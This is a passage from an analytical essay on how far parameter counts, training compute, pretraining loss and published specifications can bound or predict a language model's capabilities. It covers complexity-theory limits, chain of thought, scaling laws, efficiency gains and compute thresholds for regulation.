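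A more practical difficulty is that the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it gives no length at which a particular model must fail. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured such lengths for small transformers. Its hardest task amounts to following an object through a series of rotations and naming which of 60 orientations it ends in. Without writing down intermediate steps, models with 2 layers tracked about 8 rotations, those with 4 layers about 30, and those with 8 layers about 110. Each doubling of the depth multiplied the length by nearly four. Three points are too few to extrapolate with confidence, but if the pattern continued, a model with 80 layers could track several thousand rotations, more than most people would ask for.

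Ordinary models do much worse than that. The researchers described the same task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and made them answer immediately. Even with only four rotations, none scored above 3%, compared with 1.7% for guessing. A two-layer model trained for the task could follow eight rotations. The theorem's upper bound was therefore true but very loose for the Qwen3 models, because the architecture permitted far more than they had learned.

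### What changes when the model writes down its steps

The one-pass limit no longer applies once a model reads its own output, as Merrill and Sabharwal pointed out in 2022. Each token the model writes becomes input to another pass, so a model with 32 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can run up to 32,000 layers of computation, each depending on the one before.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t intermediate tokens. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer has no tape, so each token records the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol on the current square, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's position, looks for the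 last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol it wrote then.

If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can follow any process with a fixed number of states, including the rotations. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. The proof uses a slightly idealised form of attention, and it shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them.

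An upper bound has to hold for every system that fits the description, so one such system that can solve a problem is enough to show that the description doesn't rule that problem out. Some fixed transformer can simulate a universal machine, which runs whatever program appears in its prompt. Given enough steps and enough room to write them, neither the number of layers nor a parameter count above some modest size rules out any problem in P. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that even a single artificial neuron that repeatedly reads its own output can solve every problem in a class at least as large as P, if a different neuron can be chosen for each input length.

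Experiments by He and colleagues show how much the written steps contribute. Small models that wrote out each intermediate orientation solved the rotation task perfectly at every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers replaced that text with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, which is chance. Writing down only every second orientation didn't help either. On the competition problems in MATH-500, erasing the reasoning of four open models lowered their accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. This result is weaker evidence about architecture, because nobody knows how many of those problems one pass could solve, and the models had not been trained to answer without reasoning.

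A model described as showing no written reasoning may still exceed the one-pass limit, because some architectures send their internal state through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites results showing that such looped transformers can do whatever written reasoning can do in the same number of rounds, as long as the reasoning involves no randomness. The limit applies only when the number of rounds is fixed, so an outsider has to know that it is fixed before using the limit. That depends on how the developer runs the model as well as on its architecture.

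### Does a task need more operations than the model performs?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue for a much broader limit. They say a language model performs about N² × d operations on an input of N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. They report that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters always performs 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, regardless of what the prompt asks. They reason that a model cannot correctly do a task that needs more operations than it performs, so a model given a task whose difficulty grows as n³ or faster "will unavoidably hallucinate". They extend the conclusion to agents and to models that check other models' work.

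A system cannot complete a computation that requires more operations than it performs. But N² × d counts the operations in one pass, and a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. One of the examples is listing every string of k symbols, of which there are 2^k if there are two symbols to choose from. The list grows quickly with k, but the number of passes grows with it, because the model has to write the list out. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem covers tasks that take n³ steps, because n³ is a polynomial.

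Sikka and Sikka briefly consider reasoning models, and their intuition is that the limit still holds. One of their reasons is that each step has the same limited complexity as before, but that is true of any computer, since a processor also does a small fixed amount of work at each step. Their other reason is that the budget for reasoning tokens is too small for many tasks. This is a fair point about particular products, but it depends on the budget rather than the architecture.

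The paper's examples also fail by its own operation count. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. But a prompt that lists both matrices contains at least 2n² numbers, so N is at least 2n² and N² × d is at least 4n⁴ × d, which is always larger than n³. Another example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which according to the paper means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes if no shortcuts are allowed. An exact method published in the 1960s builds up the best routes through larger and larger groups of cities and needs on the order of 20² × 2²⁰ operations, or about 4 × 10⁸. The Llama model performs over 200 times as many operations to read a 17-token prompt.

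It may still be unable to find the route in one pass, because each stage of the method uses the results of the one before. For one-pass answers, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations is usually a tighter limit than the total number of operations.

Counting operations can still produce a valid bound if the outsider counts the operations for the whole answer and knows the minimum the task requires. Listing all 2⁴⁰ strings of 40 binary digits takes at least 2⁴⁰ tokens, or about 1.1 × 10¹². A laptop that produces 20 tokens a second would need more than 1,700 years. For most tasks, though, nobody knows the minimum, only how much work the best known method takes.

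### Limits that depended on a refuted hypothesis

Standard attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the input length. In several newer architectures, computation grows more slowly. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) argues that this makes them less capable. Its main examples involve finding the most or least similar pair in a collection of documents. The paper shows that a standard transformer can do such a task, but if the task requires quadratic time, no model that takes less time can do it.

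The proof that the tasks need quadratic time assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), a conjecture about k-SAT. The k-SAT problem is to find true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most k variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under SETH, no method does substantially better when k is large.

SETH is false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published a subexponential-time algorithm found by one of its models. Its running time eventually grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with a computer-checked proof for k = 3, which alone refutes both SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis. Szeider observes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that every lower bound that assumed either hypothesis now has a false premise.

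The argument that the newer architectures must be unable to do the task no longer holds, because its premise is false. They may still be unable to do it, and nobody has used the new algorithms to derive a fast method for comparing documents.

Some of it may be recoverable. Many proofs that start from SETH pass through a simpler problem called orthogonal vectors, which asks whether two collections of n lists of zeros and ones contain a pair, one from each, that never have a 1 in the same place. To turn k-SAT into this problem, one splits the variables into two halves and writes a list for each way of setting each half. The list has a 0 for each condition the setting satisfies and a 1 for each it doesn't. Two settings, one for each half, form a solution exactly when their lists never have a 1 in the same place. A much faster than quadratic method for orthogonal vectors would therefore give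 a fast method for k-SAT, but a fast method for k-SAT wouldn't necessarily give one for orthogonal vectors. Five years before SETH was refuted, *Fine-Grained and Parameterized Complexity* (2021), a set of lecture notes, pointed out that SETH could be false even if orthogonal vectors has no such method. Any proof that goes through orthogonal vectors can assume this weaker hypothesis instead of SETH. The hypothesis has less support than before, though, because part of the reason to believe it was that it followed from SETH.

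For inputs of practical size, the refutation changes nothing. Szeider calculates that OpenAI's faster version tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the original lower bound also described only how running time grows with input size, so it never showed that a particular model would fail on a thousand documents. And because it applied to total running time, an architecture that does less computation per step could get around it by writing enough intermediate steps.

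The other limits in this section rest on different premises, and the refutation leaves them as they were.

| Claimed limit | What it assumes | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model cannot store more independent information than its file holds | Nothing further | Proved |
| A one-pass transformer stays within TC⁰ | Numbers of length proportional to log n | Proved |
| A one-pass transformer cannot solve all systems of linear equations | TC⁰ is smaller than P | Premise unproved but widely believed |
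| A one-pass transformer cannot track rotations of unlimited length | TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class inside P | Premise unproved but widely believed |
| A faster-than-quadratic model cannot find the most similar documents | SETH | Premise false; the limit itself is open |

Many of the architectures that take less compute read the input once and keep only a fixed-size summary of it. This limits what they can do, and the limit doesn't depend on any unproven hypothesis. If the summary has m bits and the input is a random string of more than m bits, some different inputs must produce the same summary, so the model cannot then answer every question about what it read. This is the same counting argument as for stored facts, applied to the model's working memory. The limit doesn't apply if the model can reread the input.

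### How long a size limit lasts

Since the theorems exclude so little, people who say a model is too small for a task usually mean that no model of that size has done it yet. That can change quickly. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues took the number of parameters that a reference family of models would need to match a model's benchmark scores and divided it by the number the model actually has. Under their Densing Law, the size needed for a given score halves about every three and a half months among the best open models. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 11 in a year, so a score that took 86 billion parameters last December would take 8 billion now. The best scores from 13-billion-parameter models have also kept rising.

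The trend cannot continue for every kind of task. Three more years of it would shrink 8 billion parameters to about 6 million, which could store less than 3 megabytes at 3.6 bits each, far too little for a broad exam in medicine or history. Li found that factual recall at a given size has hardly improved, which suggests that this limit already matters. A small model's size is therefore better evidence that it lacks obscure knowledge than that it reasons badly.

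*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, an extreme case of reasoning in a small model. It has 7 million parameters in two layers, and it improves its answer by running them repeatedly. It scored about 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, and 8% on the harder second version. DeepSeek-R1, a general language model with 671 billion parameters, had scored about 16% on the first version. An outsider who had used that result to estimate the size required would have overestimated it by a factor of nearly 100,000. The comparison is uneven because the tiny model was trained on puzzles of this kind and can do nothing else, not even read a sentence. But a claim that some ability requires billions of parameters has to hold for specialised systems too, unless the description of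 the ability excludes them.

For general models, Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single high-end gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier on several benchmarks. One such card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and fewer in practice because running the model also takes memory. The lag may be longer for practical work than for benchmarks, because developers can tune small models to well-known tests and small models store fewer facts. It may also have changed since 2025. Still, a regulator who relied on a lag of this length to conclude that a gaming computer could not match today's best models would need to review that conclusion within months.

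## How much does training compute say about capability?

Training compute depends on both a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, so it is better evidence of capability than parameter count alone. Compute predicts pretraining loss, which in turn predicts what the model can do. The first relationship is regular enough to write as a formula, at least for a single training method. The second is much less precise, partly because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from a model after pretraining.

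### From compute to loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". Repeating this for every token in a body of text and averaging the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities gives the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 25% has a loss of 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so each can be calculated from the other.

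Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, because nobody can be sure which word will follow "I really like". The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite text. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. People call this the Chinchilla formula, after a model in the same paper.

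For the earlier example of 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.175 + 0.084 ≈ 1.95

Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by 0.037 and doubling the text by only 0.015, although either change would double the compute. An outsider who knows only the compute can therefore calculate the lowest loss achievable with it, but not the model's actual loss. With the example's 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, the best split is about 36 billion parameters and 3.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.92. Developers often choose a smaller model and more text anyway, because small models are cheaper to run.

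Splitting compute badly between parameters and training tokens can waste a lot of it. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Gopher scored 60% and Chinchilla 67.5%.

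When compute is split optimally between model size and training data, the reducible loss (the part above E) is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where C is the compute. With the fitted constants, the exponent is about −0.154, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss.

Loss follows a smooth curve because it averages over an enormous number of predictions and is the quantity that pretraining minimises. But the constants apply only to one training method and one body of text, and even for those they are uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data from a plot in the DeepMind paper and refitted the formula. Their constants give the example model a loss of 2.02 instead of 1.95, a difference larger than the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. A developer can fit constants to its own small training runs and predict the loss of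 its next large one quite well, but an outsider using someone else's constants can't expect the same accuracy.

### From loss to capability

Averaging makes loss regular, but it also hides most of what an outsider wants to know. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the model must get every one right. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% a step, it completes the task 37% of the time. If tokens for steps like these make up one in a thousand of the tokens used to measure loss, the improvement from 95% to 99% lowers the average loss by about 0.00004, which is too little to see on a chart.

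So a model can gain an important ability while its loss barely moves, and two models with the same loss can be good at different things. Over a wide enough range, though, lower loss tends to go with higher scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Chinchilla at 111 and Gopher at 104, the order their losses suggest. But the margins of error on such old models are wide, and the two ranges overlap.

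### How a compute ceiling expires

Suppose the smallest training run that produces some ability today takes C operations, and that better methods make training g times as efficient each year. After t years, the same ability needs only

C / g^t

A task that needed 10²⁵ FLOP would need 10²⁵ / 6², or about 2.8 × 10²³, two years later if efficiency improved sixfold a year. At the start, an outsider could have ruled out the task for the example model, with its 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. After about 18 months, a new model with the same compute could do it. (The old model does not improve merely because time passes.)

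Effective compute multiplies the operations in a training run by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, 10²⁵ FLOP spent two years after the reference year counts as 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a 2025 essay written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI put the growth in pretraining compute at four- to fivefold a year. If efficiency also improves three- to sixfold a year, effective compute grows 12- to 30-fold a year.

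Estimates of g vary widely depending on which models are compared. Google's PaLM, from April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It scores 115 on Epoch's index. Two years later, Meta's Llama 3-8B scored 117 with 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies that efficiency improved about 1.9-fold a year. But Microsoft's phi-3-mini, released the same month, also scored 117, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. It took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which implies a 5.8-fold improvement a year. The three scores are too close, given their margins of error, to rank the models. PaLM was also easy to match with less compute, because it was trained on very little text for its size.

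Published estimates of g use more models but disagree almost as much. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, a halving every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) fitted a modified scaling law to more than 200 results on standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023 and found a halving about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold a year in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) measured models by a combined benchmark score instead of loss and found about sixfold a year.

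| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Gain per year | Time until 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP does what 10²⁵ did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Accuracy at recognising images | 1.7× | 5 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on standard texts | 2.8× | 31 months |
| Amodei (2025) | Nothing specific (a guess) | 4× | 23 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmark score | 6× | 18 months |

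Part of the disagreement comes from how studies measure progress. Post-training improvements raise benchmark scores without lowering pretraining loss, so they count as efficiency gains only in studies that use benchmarks. Benchmarks can also overstate progress when developers tune their models to well-known tests. Benchmark-based figures are noisier than loss-based ones, but they are closer to what an outsider interested in capability wants to measure.

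The gain also depends on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed innovations from small models to see how much each had contributed. An earlier estimate had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. The innovations they tested accounted for less than 10-fold at small scale, and others from the literature accounted for less than another 10-fold. Most of the rest came from replacing an older architecture, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4-fold in one of 10²⁵. Ceilings for small training runs may therefore last longer than a value of g measured on frontier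 models would suggest.

There is reason to think g has risen since then. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish thinks progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms. An outsider who wants to rule something out should therefore use a value of g at the high end. If g is tenfold a year, the ceiling in the table would last about 14 months.

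Even that calculation assumes C is right. In practice, C is usually the compute of the smallest model known to have the ability, so the result is a prediction rather than a strict bound.

### Compute that the total leaves out

A training compute total counts every operation equally, though some improve capability more than others. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, an OpenAI model that was trained further in reasoning and writes out long chains of thought before answering. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. By the Chinchilla formula, 10% more pretraining compute would have removed only about 1.5% of the reducible loss.

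Epoch AI's best guess was that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, though OpenAI had not said whether it did. The losses OpenAI published in November 2026 support this guess, since they are almost identical for the two models, at about 0.904. The comparison still slightly overstates the effect of training, because o1 also uses more computation on each answer.

R1-Zero is a cleaner case because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that outsiders can download. According to Epoch AI, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That stage took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

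Developers were then increasing the compute for reasoning training about tenfold every three to five months. Starting from a tenth of pretraining compute, reasoning training would have caught up within about seven months, so growth at that rate could not last long. Some compute totals, such as Anthropic's, now include reasoning training, which makes them more complete. But an outsider still has to know how the developer divided the compute before inferring much from the total.

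Ranking models by total training compute can be misleading, as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 show. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model so far, and GPT-5 six months later. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-4.5 scores 137. OpenAI has not published the compute for either model, so we have only an estimate of which used more. But scale could explain most of the difference in scores only if GPT-5 had used many times the compute of GPT-4.5, and nobody has suggested that it did.

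Other gaps arise because one model can learn from another. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to copy the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each possible next token. Those probabilities carry more information than the text, which shows only the token that came next, so the student learns faster. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Meta used the same approach for the smaller Llama 4 models. The training compute total for a student usually leaves out the compute used to train the teacher and to produce its probabilities.

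Developers also train on text that other models have written. Microsoft trained phi-4 on text from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 partly on practice environments that models had built, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Reinforcement learning often also needs a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. Training one can mean generating and judging millions of responses, and Epoch AI notes that the usual compute totals count none of that work. OpenAI's researchers credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to a strong general verifier.

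An outsider who leaves out the teacher's compute will set the student's ceiling too low, but adding it makes the ceiling so high that it rules out almost nothing. If a student were trained on a few million answers from GPT-4o, all of GPT-4o's training compute would count toward the student's total, and the same would be true of every other model trained on GPT-4o's answers.

### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

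If compute is an unreliable guide to loss, a developer could publish the loss instead. A better pretraining method lowers the loss directly, so a ceiling stated in terms of loss remains valid when pretraining becomes more efficient. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers adopt loss as a shared measure. They would agree on limits based partly on loss, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The argument for loss is that modern AI gets its intelligence from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text. According to 机器之心's summary, loss also does not saturate as benchmarks do, and a developer can measure it before the riskier stages of training begin.

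At the same time, Pachocki published OpenAI's own losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them on code from its codebase that it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). It then hardly moved for almost three years, up to GPT-5.2, except for a dip to 0.876 with the larger GPT-4.5. In 2026 it fell quickly, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. If these are averages per token, GPT-4 gave the right token a typical probability of about 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%.

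Pachocki writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. Predicting what a model could do at that loss is much harder, because one ability that appeared at 0.76 is weak evidence for what will appear at 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, replied to Pachocki that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

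Critics also doubt the curve itself. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens, which alters a per-token average. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small. Ord separately objected that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code more than on other text.

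Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's losses. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not the loss values, because each company measures loss on its own code. Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. The table lists the losses alongside scores on Epoch's capability index and Anthropic's internal version of it. The losses and Anthropic's scores come from 机器之心's report of the reply.

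| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and Anthropic's index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss and score than o3, so a limit on loss set between them would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, but Epoch's scores, which Anthropic did not produce, rank the models in the same order.

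The two measures have also sped up at different times. The best score on Epoch's index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI notes that this speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Then, in early 2026, the loss began to fall about seven times as fast, but 机器之心 reports that METR found no acceleration of that size in the index.

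Loss is still useful. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested how much it leaves unexplained, using 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text newer than any of the models' training data, adjusted for differences in how the models split text into tokens, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the index from loss and release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in the index. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress came from something other than lower loss.

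A ceiling on capability inferred from loss would therefore also go out of date, by about 7 index points a year, or a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, and it might not hold if a limit on loss pushed developers to put all their resources into post-training. Measuring loss on web pages or other text instead of code made little difference, which weakens Ord's objection about code, at least for open models.

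Developers could also easily distort published losses once a limit depended on them. Ivanov gives an extreme example: a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, but could be as capable as you like in every other way. Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 lists them, are more realistic. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift away from the training text. Each can make the loss look worse without harming the finished product, which could lead an outsider to set the upper bound on capability too low. Understating a benchmark-based index is harder, because the developer must either sell a worse product or lie about its scores.

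### Compute as a floor for concern

A common view is that regulators can use compute to identify which models to worry about, but not to show that any model is safe. Epoch AI makes a good case for the first claim. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the same unit applies to every company. The strongest models will probably continue to come from the developers that spend the most on compute. An imperfect measure with those properties may be better for deciding whom to examine first than a precise one that is available only after release.

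But high training compute does not set a lower bound on capability. Falcon-180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It scores 111 on Epoch's index, while phi-3-mini, released seven months later and trained with a fiftieth of the compute, scores 117. High training compute is a reason to test a model, but testing may reveal little cause for concern.

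Training compute does set some ceiling on capability, so the second half of the view, that it sets none, is slightly too strong. At the storage rate given earlier, a model needs about 7.6 billion parameters to hold English Wikipedia word for word, and training a model of that size on Wikipedia's roughly 6 billion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a single pass. So an ordinary model trained from scratch with 10¹⁹ FLOP, about nine hours on one A100 chip, cannot recite Wikipedia. A mixture-of-experts model could need less compute because it has fewer active parameters. This ceiling is too far below the frontier to settle any current dispute about dangerous abilities.

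Near the frontier, the evidence is against treating any amount of training compute as a fixed ceiling on capability. IT之家 reports that McCandlish has warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP may miss capable models, and would miss some of Anthropic's own.

Even a floor for concern needs a date, and how it should be revised depends on its purpose. Suppose someone chose 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023 as the least compute that could produce a particular danger. If training methods become six times more efficient each year, the equivalent figure for late-2026 methods is about 4.6 × 10²³. That is less than the compute used to train the 8-billion-parameter example, so the floor would include many models that run on a laptop. A floor meant only to identify the strongest current models need not fall as fast, but it must stay below the compute those models use.

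## How accurately can benchmark scores be predicted from published figures?

An outsider can also predict benchmark scores without first estimating loss, by fitting a curve to models whose descriptions and scores are both public. The fit has a margin of error, and the scores of later models show whether it was wide enough.

### Predicting scores from a model's documentation

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected the papers, blog posts and configuration files of 92 open models released between 2019 and 2024. For each model, they recorded the parameter count, training tokens, architectural details, and the shares of web pages, code, books and other sources in the training text. They then repeatedly trained a program made of many small decision trees on two-thirds of the models and used it to predict the remaining third's scores on 12 benchmarks.

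The table gives the average error, in percentage points, on five of the benchmarks. The first column of errors comes from ignoring the description and guessing the median score every time.

| Benchmark | Task | Median guess | Size and tokens only | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Broad multiple-choice exam | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
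| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| LAMBADA | Supplying the last word of a passage | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

On MMLU, model size and training tokens alone cut the average error from 12 points to 4. HumanEval is harder to predict, and even the full set of features leaves an error of about 7 points. Across the 12 benchmarks, the extra features reduced the error by 3% to 28% compared with size and tokens alone, which on most benchmarks is about one point or less.

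One of the most useful extra features was the share of code in the training text. Models with more than about 20 to 25% code wrote better programs but did worse on language tasks. Since developers who use a lot of code may also differ in other ways, Liu and colleagues trained small models on different mixtures, and the results largely agreed. Architectural choices unrelated to size, such as how the model encodes the positions of words, made little difference.

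Predictions from published figures alone might be slightly less accurate than those in the last column of the table. Few developers publish their full data mixture, so the researchers also gave each model an empty prompt, collected 5,000 to 10,000 samples of its output, and had another model sort them by type. The share of web-like text in these samples correlated strongly (0.92) with the share in the training data, where that was known. This method can recover a missing specification, but it requires access to the model.

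The method also works only for models similar to those in the collection, which were trained on roughly 50 billion to 3 trillion tokens. The earlier example of a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens is well outside that range. The study also left out mixture-of-experts models and all post-trained models, and therefore nearly every current commercial product.

### Why equal compute does not give equal scores

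Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, had already offered an explanation of why models with similar compute score so differently. They gathered scores on eight benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer built the same way at different sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers then looked for a few weighted averages of the scores from which they could reconstruct the individual scores. Three averages accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% on its own. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming.

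Within a family, each of these abilities S rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S ≈ θ × log C + ν

For general ability, the line fits each family well (R² above 0.9). But θ and ν differ between families, because some developers get more ability from each operation. This is how phi-3-mini could outscore Falcon-180B with a fiftieth of the compute. An outsider who knows only a model's compute can't tell which line it is on. They could find the line from public scores for two or three smaller models in the same family, but the first model of a new family has no such predecessors.

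In the paper's most striking predictions, Ruan and colleagues used weaker models' results and GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests to predict quite precisely how GPT-4 would perform as an agent. They did this without specifications, and could not have used training compute because OpenAI had not published it. An outsider who can run a few simple tests is therefore in a much better position to predict a model's performance than one who has only its description.

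### A score that one model in fifty exceeds

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that only 2% of models with a given pretraining compute exceed, which it calls a capability boundary, rather than the score of a typical model. The researchers used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that closed in March 2025, and tested about 2,400 more themselves. Most are post-trained versions of someone else's base model, and the researchers count each version as having the same pretraining compute as its base.

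The boundary is an S-shaped curve in z, the base-10 logarithm of the compute:

boundary = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

Here y₀ is the score at very low compute, L is how far the score can rise above y₀, β sets how steeply it rises, and a sets where the rise happens. The researchers do not allow β to be negative, so the boundary never falls as compute grows.

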